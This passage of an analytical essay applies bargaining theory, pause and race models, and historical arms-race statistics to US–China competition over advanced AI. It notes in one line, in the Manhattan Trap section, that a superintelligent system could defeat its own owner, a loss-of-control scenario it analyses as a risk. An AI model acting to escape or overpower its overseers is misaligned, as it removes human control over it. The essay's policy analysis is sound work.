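- Between 9% and 17%, they may stop immediately or never.
- Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so mutual racing without end is no longer stable.

These thresholds are low because the hazard is extreme. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm must put the chance above 38% before it would stop first. Less danger requires more trust, which fits the pattern in their other paper.

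Faster detection can backfire when trust is low, because each firm may be tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium for the two firms once the average detection delay falls below 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring between Washington and Beijing could therefore be worse than none if neither side trusts the other and neither wants to stop first.

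### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rational players may deploy artificial general intelligence even when they expect to lose from doing so. The paper calls the conditions under which they do this the "suicide region" and argues that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

A simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose that deployment costs *I*, causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise gives the first player a prize *V*. The catastrophe costs each player *D*, whoever causes it, and the second player wins nothing. If a player is certain that its rival will deploy when it does not, its choices are worth:

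- Deploy first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*
- Wait: −*pD*

The term *pD* appears in the payoffs for both deploying and waiting, so it cancels. The player deploys whenever (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. With *V* = 10, *I* = 1, *p* = 20% and *D* = 100, deploying is worth −13 and waiting −20, so deploying is better.

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, affects the decision only if waiting changes the probability of catastrophe. If the rival also holds back with probability *q*, waiting is worth −(1 − *q*)*pD*, so *D* no longer cancels. In the numerical example, the player prefers to wait once *q* exceeds 35%, or 3.5% if *D* is ten times as large. A larger catastrophe then discourages deployment, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where rivals can see restraint and reciprocate.

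The paper defends its assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from the choice of whether to start one. The RAND model covers that choice, which is why mutual restraint can be stable there. But a race that has started can still be reversible. Neither the United States nor China has deployed a system that decides the race, and a leader about six months ahead can pause for some time and keep the lead.

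Gan considers two assumptions about the follower, which change how much the size of the catastrophe matters to the leader's decision to pause. If the danger ends once the leader finishes safely, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. If the follower will create nearly the same danger anyway, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. The size of the catastrophe then matters much less, and the leader gives up part of its lead for very little safety.

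The two views also differ on what would happen after a serious but survivable AI accident. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, such a "warning shot" does not stop the race, because the winner still takes everything. The paper proposes either making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice one player's loss from ruin, or sharing the prize with the loser. Sharing seems more practical between states, since no court could make a great power pay such damages. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only racing is stable when both governments put the hazard at 3% a year. If an accident convinced them it was 10%, pacing would become stable too, although they would still have to trust each other enough to choose it.

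## Why rivals fail to reach a deal, and when that leads to war

Two governments that both see the danger of an AI race may still fail to agree to slow down, and one may even attack the other's AI projects. Political scientists explain both outcomes with a theory of bargaining that was first used to explain war.

### Fearon's puzzle

War costs lives and money even for the winner. Both sides would therefore have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war produces. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why rivals sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

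In his example, two states have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state. Both prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to war, so many deals are possible.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would do harm worth *a* to A and *b* to B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If A builds up its army, *p* rises and the range moves in A's favour, but it does not get narrower. Growing strength alone therefore does not explain why states fight.

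One explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If each state in the example thinks it has an 80% chance, war seems worth $60 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them $60. The range of acceptable deals disappears once each side puts its own chance above 70%. They could correct the mistake by showing each other their forces, but each gets better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust the other's claims.

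AI makes this problem worse because outsiders cannot test the models that companies keep for internal use. A government that is behind may pretend to be close, and one that is ahead may hide its lead to avoid alarming its rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views on what to do. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far their rivals have got, and she concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. But a faster race also gives both sides more reason for secrecy, so it may not be more open. Brundage considers speed itself dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

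Some prizes also seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually offer money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even without such offers, two states could hold a lottery for the throne with the same odds as a war, and both would be better off because they would avoid the damage of a war. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result. Similarly, only one country can be first to superintelligence, but two rivals could share the benefits if the loser trusted the winner to hand over a share.

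### A state that expects to become weaker

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. It can lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. A state would win a war today with probability 0.6, and the winner keeps the prize for both periods. The state loses 0.1 by fighting in either period. Attacking today is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

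If the state does not attack, its rival offers it a share of the prize in each period. Today the rival can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will offer only what the state could get by fighting then. That is *q* − 0.1, where *q* is the state's chance of winning tomorrow. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *q* − 0.1 to the state, and it attacks if *q* is below 0.2.

| Chance of winning tomorrow | Share it will get tomorrow | Share it needs today to stay at peace | Result |
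|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 | Peace |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.8 | Peace |
| 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 | Peace, just |
| 10% | 0 | 1.1 | War |

Both sides would do better with a deal than with the war in the last row. If war also lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1, the rival can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting. A deal that gave the state 0.6 in each period would be worth 1.2 to the state and 0.8 to the rival. But in the second period the rival will be strong enough to keep everything, and nobody can hold it to a promise to share. The state knows this, so it goes to war.

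The threshold of 0.2 depends on who makes the offers. If the weakening state could make the offers tomorrow, it could claim up to *q* + 0.1, the most its rival would give up to avoid a war. It would then have no reason to attack today, even if its chance of winning were about to fall to zero.

Powell found a general condition behind this kind of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In a version of his model with endless periods and patient states, where war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the weakening state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize and about 67 points if it destroys two fifths. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough.

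The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. When war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a sudden fall of 40 points meets the condition, but four falls of 10 points in successive periods do not. The rising state has time to make concessions, and the weakening state can still fight later if the concessions stop.

### A rival close to a decisive lead in AI

An AI breakthrough could shift power unusually fast. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear that powerful AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. A government that expected to lose its country's independence to the United States might attack American data centres first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

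Private ownership of the leading AI companies may not reassure such a government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

But the fearful government would have to believe that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the other country. In the two-period example, let *r* be the probability that the state's chance of winning drops to zero tomorrow, and suppose it otherwise stays at 60%. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.5(1 − *r*), so the state attacks only if *r* is above 80%. A government that was 90% sure of each of the three beliefs, and treated them as independent, would put *r* at 73% and would not attack.

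However, this result assumes that both periods matter equally. A government that fears for its country's survival may care far more about the next several decades than about the next few years. The table shows how the threshold changes if the second period counts ten times as much as the first. The costs of war are in units of the first period's prize, and all the values are invented.

| Weight of the second period | Cost of war | State attacks if *r* is above |
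|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% |
| 10 | 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | Never attacks |

If leaders who take a long view believed they could wreck a rival's AI project with little harm to themselves, for example with a cyberattack, even a 7% chance of losing everything by not acting would justify the attack. If they expected a nuclear war, they would hold back even if they were certain of falling behind. On this reasoning, covert sabotage is a more likely response to an AI lead than open war, and much of the risk of a major war comes from sabotage that escalates.

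In his essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that an AI lead would not be decisive against a nuclear power. It would be decisive only if AGI made possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. An enemy facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons keep a country that is losing the AI race from becoming helpless, which removes the main motive for preventive war.

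The weak point in this argument is that leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that they could attack because they expect a decisive AI weapon, even if no such weapon is possible. He advises whoever leads the race not to oversell AGI's military potential. That advice is hard to follow, because AI companies influence what people believe about AGI much more than the American government does, and they attract investment by promising a revolution. Fearon himself accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces for a while, and that trying to restore them could be dangerous.

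China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. Because Chinese models are about six months behind, that strategy may look much better than a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider the probability of preventive war over AI low in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting it. This fits the two-period example, in which the attacker is strong today and expects to become weaker. That describes a country about to lose its monopoly better than one that is already behind.

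### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest think it would be difficult for the leader to reassure rivals who fear future domination, for two reasons. First, the leader's promise has to hold after it becomes far more powerful. A penalty that looks large today, such as lost trade, could seem trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously through AI. Second, intentions change. A Chinese government that trusted the current American president would still have to worry about the next one, and about how absolute power might change either of them.

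Public promises are especially weak here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments could normally retaliate later, but not if the United States had already become dominant.

Actions that make domination harder are more convincing. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern AI models, and building limits into the hardware. As a precedent, they point to the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

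Partial reassurance can prevent a war if a government's estimate of *r* is close to the threshold for attacking. In the fourth row of the table, a government attacks if it puts *r* at 45% but not if it puts *r* at 35%.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states rely on threats of sabotage instead of promises. The proposed system, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

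MAIM would avoid the commitment problem. A government that can stop its rival's project at the last moment does not need to trust the rival's promises or start a war early. MAIM could also make accidents less likely, if the threat of sabotage kept both countries from rushing towards superintelligence.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is not credible. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither can destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

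A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how serious the intelligence problem could be. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 10% of years. Spies detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Real alarms then occur in 8% of years and false ones in 9%, so if every alarm led to sabotage, more than half of the sabotage would hit projects that were not bids for dominance.

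MAIM also requires both countries to leave their data centres open to attack. A government that hardens its data centres against terrorists or ordinary spies weakens the system, and its rival might see this as preparation for a race. Mueller notes that deliberately keeping the American AI industry vulnerable would be physically difficult because it is so large and has so much spare capacity, and politically difficult because private companies own most of it.

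A country also can't easily deter sabotage by threatening to respond in kind. A state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange in which each side destroys the other's AI projects, because the leader would lose more. A threat of harsher retaliation is less credible when the attack is small, and the victim can't carry it out without knowing who attacked. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States can survive whatever course the race takes. This would not change the pace of AI development, so it would do little about accidents.

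### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project to build superintelligence before China does, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a project are also reasons against it. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, the project is dangerous in three ways:

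- **War.** Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. If they could steal its results, the United States would gain little from it. If they could not, they would have a reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** Only very rapid progress would give one country a decisive advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control the system. A system able to defeat every army could also defeat its owner's.
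- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign countries, so an American victory could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their numerical example, both countries get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, it expects 10*t* from holding back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing, so it holds back if *t* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Even imperfect inspections could create that much confidence.

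The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, *t* would have to be above 50%. If it were more than 10, each country would race even if it were certain the other would not, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. The best objection to the Manhattan Trap is that a government could easily value a lone victory that highly. If superintelligence is decisive, winning would be worth a great deal, and a country with no competitor would have more time to make superintelligence safe. The prospect of concentrated power is also a weak deterrent, because the leaders who choose whether to race may expect to hold that power.

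The trust dilemma would describe leaders' situation only if they regarded the shared dangers as large and likely. Similarly, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once a model of the race includes cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse.

### Why a pause is hard to agree on

A deal to slow AI faces a further commitment problem, because the deal itself can change who is stronger. Disputes over strategic territory raise the same problem. One of Powell's examples is the Golan Heights in 1967, where a concession would have strengthened the other side in later negotiations. A leader that slows down while its rival catches up loses some of its bargaining power. It then has to trust an equally capable rival not to demand more or abandon the deal and race ahead.

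Powell's condition suggests that the two countries should slow down in small steps. If each step changes the balance only a little, each side can check that the other has complied before it gives up more. An agreement to stop everything at once requires much more trust. But small steps take time, and they may not slow AI enough if dangerous systems are only a year or two away.

### Inspection and security

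Each country also needs to know whether the other is cheating, but what inspectors must see to confirm that a country is complying can also help its enemies attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman summarise, see this problem as the main reason arms control is rare. If the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating would still endanger the inspected country, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would rather stop arming.

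This trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI is harder to inspect, as Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need to examine the systems closely. And because AI is present throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close examination could reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

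One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it a technical marker. Missiles and space rockets show that this can work. The United States and the Soviet Union deployed them in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets stood on open launch pads. Both countries had a self-interested reason to move their missiles underground, which was to protect them, while a state that wants to hide a military AI system has no such reason to mark it. The cartel would also do little to prevent accidents, because a company could lose control of a civilian system that complied with every rule.

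Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a narrower agreement that covers only superintelligence. With current methods, building it would take the largest data centres, which satellites can see. A country could also keep these separate from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn fewer secrets. However, these data centres can also train ordinary commercial models, and satellite photographs cannot show which kind of model is being trained. Better algorithms, or a way to spread training across many small sites, would make cheating harder to detect.

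Brundage suggests accounting for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could work out how much computing power a country has and ask how the country used it. The aim is to reduce "dark compute", the part nobody can explain, to an acceptable level. *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on the same idea for tracing existing chips. Special hardware could confirm that a system still has certain properties without revealing everything about it.

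Even good accounting may miss many chips. If a country has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, 100,000 are unaccounted for. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs, and that number falls as algorithms improve.

Brundage's plan would punish violations in stages, from losing access to new chips to trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. Agreed standards would also set a clear point at which sabotage is justified, which MAIM lacks. But the plan still needs inspectors inside sensitive facilities, so it faces the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. It is more likely to work for a few very large projects than for AI in general.

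### From conditions to probabilities

Bargaining theory shows that war over AI becomes more likely if power shifts faster, if an attack looks less harmful to the attacker, or if leaders give more weight to the distant future. A deal to slow AI becomes less likely if cheating is harder to detect or if inspections reveal more secrets. The theory does not show how much these factors change the likelihood of war or a deal. In the two-period example, a state attacks only if its beliefs fall on one side of a threshold.

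To estimate the probability of an attack, we would need to know how likely leaders' estimates of *r* are to exceed that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80%. If leaders' estimates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, the chance of an attack would be 20%. If they were always below 50%, the chance would be zero. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree dramatically about the likelihood of preventive conflict, with Hendrycks at the high end and Burdette at the low end.

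State rivalry, rather than competition between companies, would account for nearly all of the risk of preventive war over AI, however large that risk is. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and are well behind the United States in AI, but neither has an obvious reason to attack American data centres, because neither expects the United States to destroy it. How much the risk of preventive war raises the multiplier depends on the baseline risk of catastrophe without rivalry. Two extra percentage points give a multiplier of 1.1 if the baseline is 20%, and 3 if it is 1%.

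## How often past arms races ended in war

Records of past arms races give a rough idea of how often they end in war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published figures implying that a dispute is 19 times as likely to end in war if it follows an arms race. Other researchers then counted the cases differently, and two of the best-known recounts give ratios of about 2 and 3.

### Wallace's 99 disputes

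In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) asked whether an arms race makes a serious dispute between major powers more likely to become a full-scale war. A dispute was serious if at least one side threatened to use force. Later researchers count a similar category, militarized disputes, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force.

To measure an arms race, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending over time. He then multiplied the two powers' rates of spending growth before the dispute to get an index. If both budgets were growing by 10% a year, the index would be 100, but if one was growing by 10% and the other by 1%, it would be 10. He intended the index to be high only when both powers were arming quickly.

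| | Became a war | Did not become a war | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes after an arms race | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| Other disputes | 3 | 68 | 4.2% |

Dividing 82% by 4.2% gives a risk ratio of 19.4. The odds ratio is much higher, at 104, because so many disputes in the first row became wars. The result depends heavily on the three wars in the second row. If six of the 71 disputes in that row had become wars instead of three, the risk ratio would have been 9.7.

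Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an important early warning sign and may play a central part in escalation. He related this to the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, calls the idea behind the study the "tinderbox hypothesis", which holds that an arms race does not necessarily cause a war but creates a situation in which a small spark can start one.

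### Problems with the count

Wallace split each war among several powers into pairs of states and counted every pair as a separate case, so most of his evidence came from the two world wars. He counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a new case, although the Second World War had been going on for years. Such pairs are not independent, because a state that joins a war is often responding to fighting that has already begun.

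Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 23 wars in the first row were pairs from the world wars. Counting each world war once would leave five wars and five peaceful disputes, so the share that became wars would fall from 82% to 50%. The risk ratio would drop substantially, from 19 to 12, but the association would still be strong.

Because Wallace's index multiplied the two powers' growth rates, he could have classified a rapid build-up by one side as an arms race. If one power's budget grows by 25% a year and the other's by 4%, the product is 100, the same as when both grow by 10%. Wallace also never published his index values, so other researchers could not reproduce his classification.

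Morrow also points out that Wallace looked for arms races only before serious disputes, so his data leave out any race that never produced one. The omission matters because arms may deter disputes. A state that faces a stronger rival has more to lose from a war, so it may avoid confrontations.

Suppose an arms race halves the chance of a dispute, from 20% to 10%, but doubles the chance that a dispute becomes a war, from 10% to 20%. The chance of war is 2% with or without the race. Wallace's method would still give a risk ratio of 2, because it leaves out the disputes that the race prevented.

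### Recounts by Diehl, Horn and Sample

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, re-examined disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970. He counted each dispute once instead of splitting it into pairs of countries, and he counted an arms race only if both sides' average military spending growth passed a threshold over a set period. By this measure, only three of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race became wars. The other ten of the 13 wars did not follow an arms race.

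Diehl's sample contained 86 disputes, so the ten wars without an arms race came from the other 74. Of the disputes with an arms race, 25% escalated to war, compared with 13.5% of those without one, a risk ratio of 1.9. One table in the article has slightly different counts, 3 of 13 and 9 of 73, which give the same ratio. Diehl saw no real relationship between arms races and escalation, even after controlling for differences between the 19th and 20th centuries and for build-ups by one side only.

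In 1984, Mike Horn also used thresholds for both sides and kept each dispute whole, but he found a stronger link between arms races and war. According to Morrow, at most nine of the 15 disputes that followed a six-year arms race became wars, and at most six of the 13 that followed a 12-year race. If Horn's sample had the same 86 disputes and 13 wars as Diehl's, those shares would imply risk ratios of up to 11 for six-year races and 5 for 12-year races. The definition of an arms race can therefore change the answer as much as the choice of disputes.

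In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tested the rival measures on different sets of disputes. In every combination, disputes were significantly more likely to become wars after an arms race. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed the results only slightly, and in the opposite direction from what critics had assumed. The table includes her test of Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes involving major states.

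| Researcher | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19.4 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If we treat the disputes as independent, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the counts reasonably well, is 0.6 to 5.8 for Diehl and 1.7 to 6.0 for Sample. Diehl's data fit a ratio of 3.2 about as well as they fit no effect. He had only 12 disputes that followed an arms race, so he could easily have missed a real effect. Wallace's interval is about 6 to 60, but his disputes were clearly not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

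Sample also found that many of the arms-race disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were followed within five years by war between the same countries. Counting those later wars would raise the share of arms races that ended in war, but the same five-year window has to apply to disputes without an arms race. If, for example, four of Diehl's nine peaceful disputes after an arms race and ten of the 64 peaceful disputes without one led to war within five years, the share ending in war would be 58% with an arms race and 27% without. The risk ratio would be 2.2, hardly higher than before.

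#### From a single race to all wars

The risk ratio compares disputes that followed an arms race with those that did not. The effect on the total number of wars requires a separate calculation. In Sample's data, 31 of the 257 disputes became wars. If all 257 had escalated at 8.3%, the rate for disputes without an arms race, about 21 would have become wars. Arms races therefore multiplied the number of wars by 1.4, assuming they caused the whole difference. The same calculation gives 1.1 for Diehl's data and 6.2 for Wallace's.

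These figures are lower than the risk ratios because most disputes had no arms race before them. Similarly, Richardson counted 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, and historians mentioned an arms race in only ten of them. The 3.2 is more relevant to two powers that are already racing, and the 1.4 to a long period in which arms races start and end.

### Races that could have prevented disputes

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied pairs of "strategic rivals", states that see each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. They identified arms races from how each pair armed, whether or not a dispute followed. This let them include the missing races and test whether arms races prevent disputes.

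They found instead that rivals in an arms race were more likely both to have disputes and to go to war. This makes the earlier risk ratios look too low, because they cover only the second step, from dispute to war. If an arms race made disputes 1.5 times as likely (an invented figure) and each dispute 3.2 times as likely to escalate to war, it would make war 4.8 times as likely.

Gibler and colleagues also used a selection model, which estimates the chance of a dispute and the chance of war together. This accounts for the disputes in the data not being a random sample of the situations in which two states might have fought. They still found no sign of deterrence. But their sample includes rivals of every size, and great powers may behave differently.

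### The pattern after 1945

The most relevant historical evidence for the United States and China is from the nuclear age. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to all militarized disputes. Mutual build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states or two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state.

Sample found that the pattern of escalation among major states disappeared after the Second World War, and that the patterns in the other two groups also changed substantially. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers' nuclear build-up never led to direct fighting between them.

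Nuclear weapons are a plausible reason for the change, because they make war between major powers far more destructive. In the bargaining model, when both sides would lose more in a war, they would accept a wider range of deals to avoid it. But much else changed after 1945, including alliances, trade and attitudes to conquest, so comparing the periods before and after cannot separate these causes. Nuclear weapons also don't rule out war. India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

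The lack of a pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because there are so few wars to study. Even if the major powers had gone through 30 disputes during arms races since 1945 without a war, the true chance of such a dispute becoming a war could still be almost 10%. That is higher than the 8.3% for disputes without an arms race in Sample's earlier data. The post-1945 record is therefore too small to show whether arms races between nuclear powers are harmless or merely less likely to end in war than they used to be.

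Sample's 2002 results also suggest that territorial disputes are much more likely to escalate than others under almost all circumstances. The dispute over Taiwan is territorial, so it would be dangerous even if neither the United States nor China were building up its forces.

### A 2025 study of military spending

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) compares military spending with armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years, without trying to identify arms races. It counts any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. It compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as a permanently hostile neighbour. It also accounts for worldwide trends and whether the country was recently in conflict.

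They found no increase in conflict in the first few years after spending rose. After ten years, a 12% rise in spending went with a 2% lower chance of conflict (about 25.5% instead of 26%, for example), and the reduction remained after 20 years. But it came almost entirely from civil wars and other internal conflicts. Higher spending had no clear effect on conflicts between states in this analysis.

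Benmelech and Monteiro then looked at pairs of countries and added up both sides' spending. They again found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. When they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies, an 11% rise in joint spending reduced the chance of conflict by 5.3% ten years later. If this relationship held, doubling joint spending would reduce the chance of conflict by about 30%, a risk ratio of 0.7. But a doubling is far larger than the changes they usually observed, and their sample of pairs included only 61 conflicts.

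The two studies measured different things, so this result may not contradict Gibler and colleagues. Joint spending can rise because both countries arm or because only one does, and the typical rise of 11% is much smaller than in an arms race. A battle that kills 25 people is also much smaller than a war between great powers. Moderate spending could deter small conflicts even if an intense race between rivals makes a major war more likely.

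The effect also depended on the type of government. A 12% increase in spending reduced the long-run chance of conflict by 3.6% in democracies but raised it by 0.84% in autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro take this as a sign that the purpose of a build-up matters. The contrast is weak evidence about a race between the United States and China, because the effect in the country data came mainly from internal conflicts.

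They did find that military spending makes wars deadlier. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 1.8% rise in annual battle deaths, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people. An arms race that made war slightly less likely but much more destructive could therefore still increase the chance of mass death on a global scale.

### Cause, preparation or symptom

Arms races and wars may be associated for at least three reasons. An arms race may cause war by increasing fear and mistrust, and by strengthening leaders who favour force. A government may arm because it already expects a war. Or a bitter rivalry may cause both the arms race and the war, even if the arms make no difference.

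Rivalry alone could produce a ratio as large as Sample's. Suppose that 50 disputes are between bitter rivals and 150 are between other states. The rivals' disputes become wars 30% of the time and the others 5% of the time, whatever weapons the states have. If 40 of the rivals' disputes and ten of the others follow an arms race, the expected results are:

- **After an arms race**, 12.5 wars in 50 disputes, or 25%.
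- **Without an arms race**, 10 wars in 150 disputes, or 6.7%.

The risk ratio is 3.75, although arms races have no effect on war in this example.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, their reply to Sample, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) mainly argued that researchers should stop repeating the dispute over whether arms races and war are associated, and instead test whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. They also wanted more studies that follow states over long periods. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) made the related point that researchers should study arms races in the context of rivalry.

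The timing of a build-up helps only a little in determining whether it made war more likely. Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war in 1998, after a mutual build-up that arguably began in 1996. The build-up could have made the war more likely, or both governments could have armed because they saw it coming two years ahead. Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War*, concluded that states do anticipate war, at least when they are in a continuing territorial conflict, but that they make their final preparations after relations have deteriorated. This fits the "steps-to-war" theory, in which policies such as arms build-ups raise the chance that a territorial dispute leads to war. On that view, earlier arming still makes war more likely, even if states make their final preparations because they expect it.

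Each kind of study can rule out some explanations but not others:

| Design | What it helps rule out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare disputes with and without an earlier arms race | A chance pattern, if the sample is large | Expected war; rivalry; missing cases of deterrence |
| Identify arms races first, then look for disputes and wars | Deterrence hidden by the choice of cases | Expected war; differences in hostility between pairs |
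| Compare a country with itself over time | Lasting hostility and geography | A recent rise in hostility; expected war |
| Study a rise in arms that has nothing to do with the rival | Expected war; rivalry | Other effects of whatever caused the rise |

The last design would give the best evidence that arms races cause war. It could examine, for example, a state that expands its forces because its oil revenue suddenly rises. Such cases are rare, and an arms race needs two states that build up together. The studies described here mostly use the other designs, so they provide stronger evidence that arms races are a warning sign of war than of how many wars the arms caused.

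Which effects to count also depends on the purpose of the estimate. For a treaty that limits weapons but leaves two states hostile, only the effect of the arms matters. The risk multiplier should also include wars that rivalry causes in other ways. But the ratio of 3.2 does not measure that wider effect either, because it compares disputes with and without an arms race, and many of the disputes without one were also between rivals.

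### How much applies to AI

A reasonable estimate is that an arms race multiplies the chance of a dispute between the United States and China ending in war by 1 to 3. The multiplier is 1 if nuclear weapons have removed the past link between arms races and war, and 3 if the pattern in Sample's 1997 data still holds. It could be below 1 if deterrence works, but the direct evidence for this from wars between states is weak.

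AI could raise the ratio above 3 if it shifted power suddenly, because sudden shifts make war more likely in Powell's bargaining model. Most military budgets change gradually. The historical studies classify races mainly by how fast spending grows. Richardson thought it also mattered whether that growth was accelerating, but later researchers have mostly neglected this.

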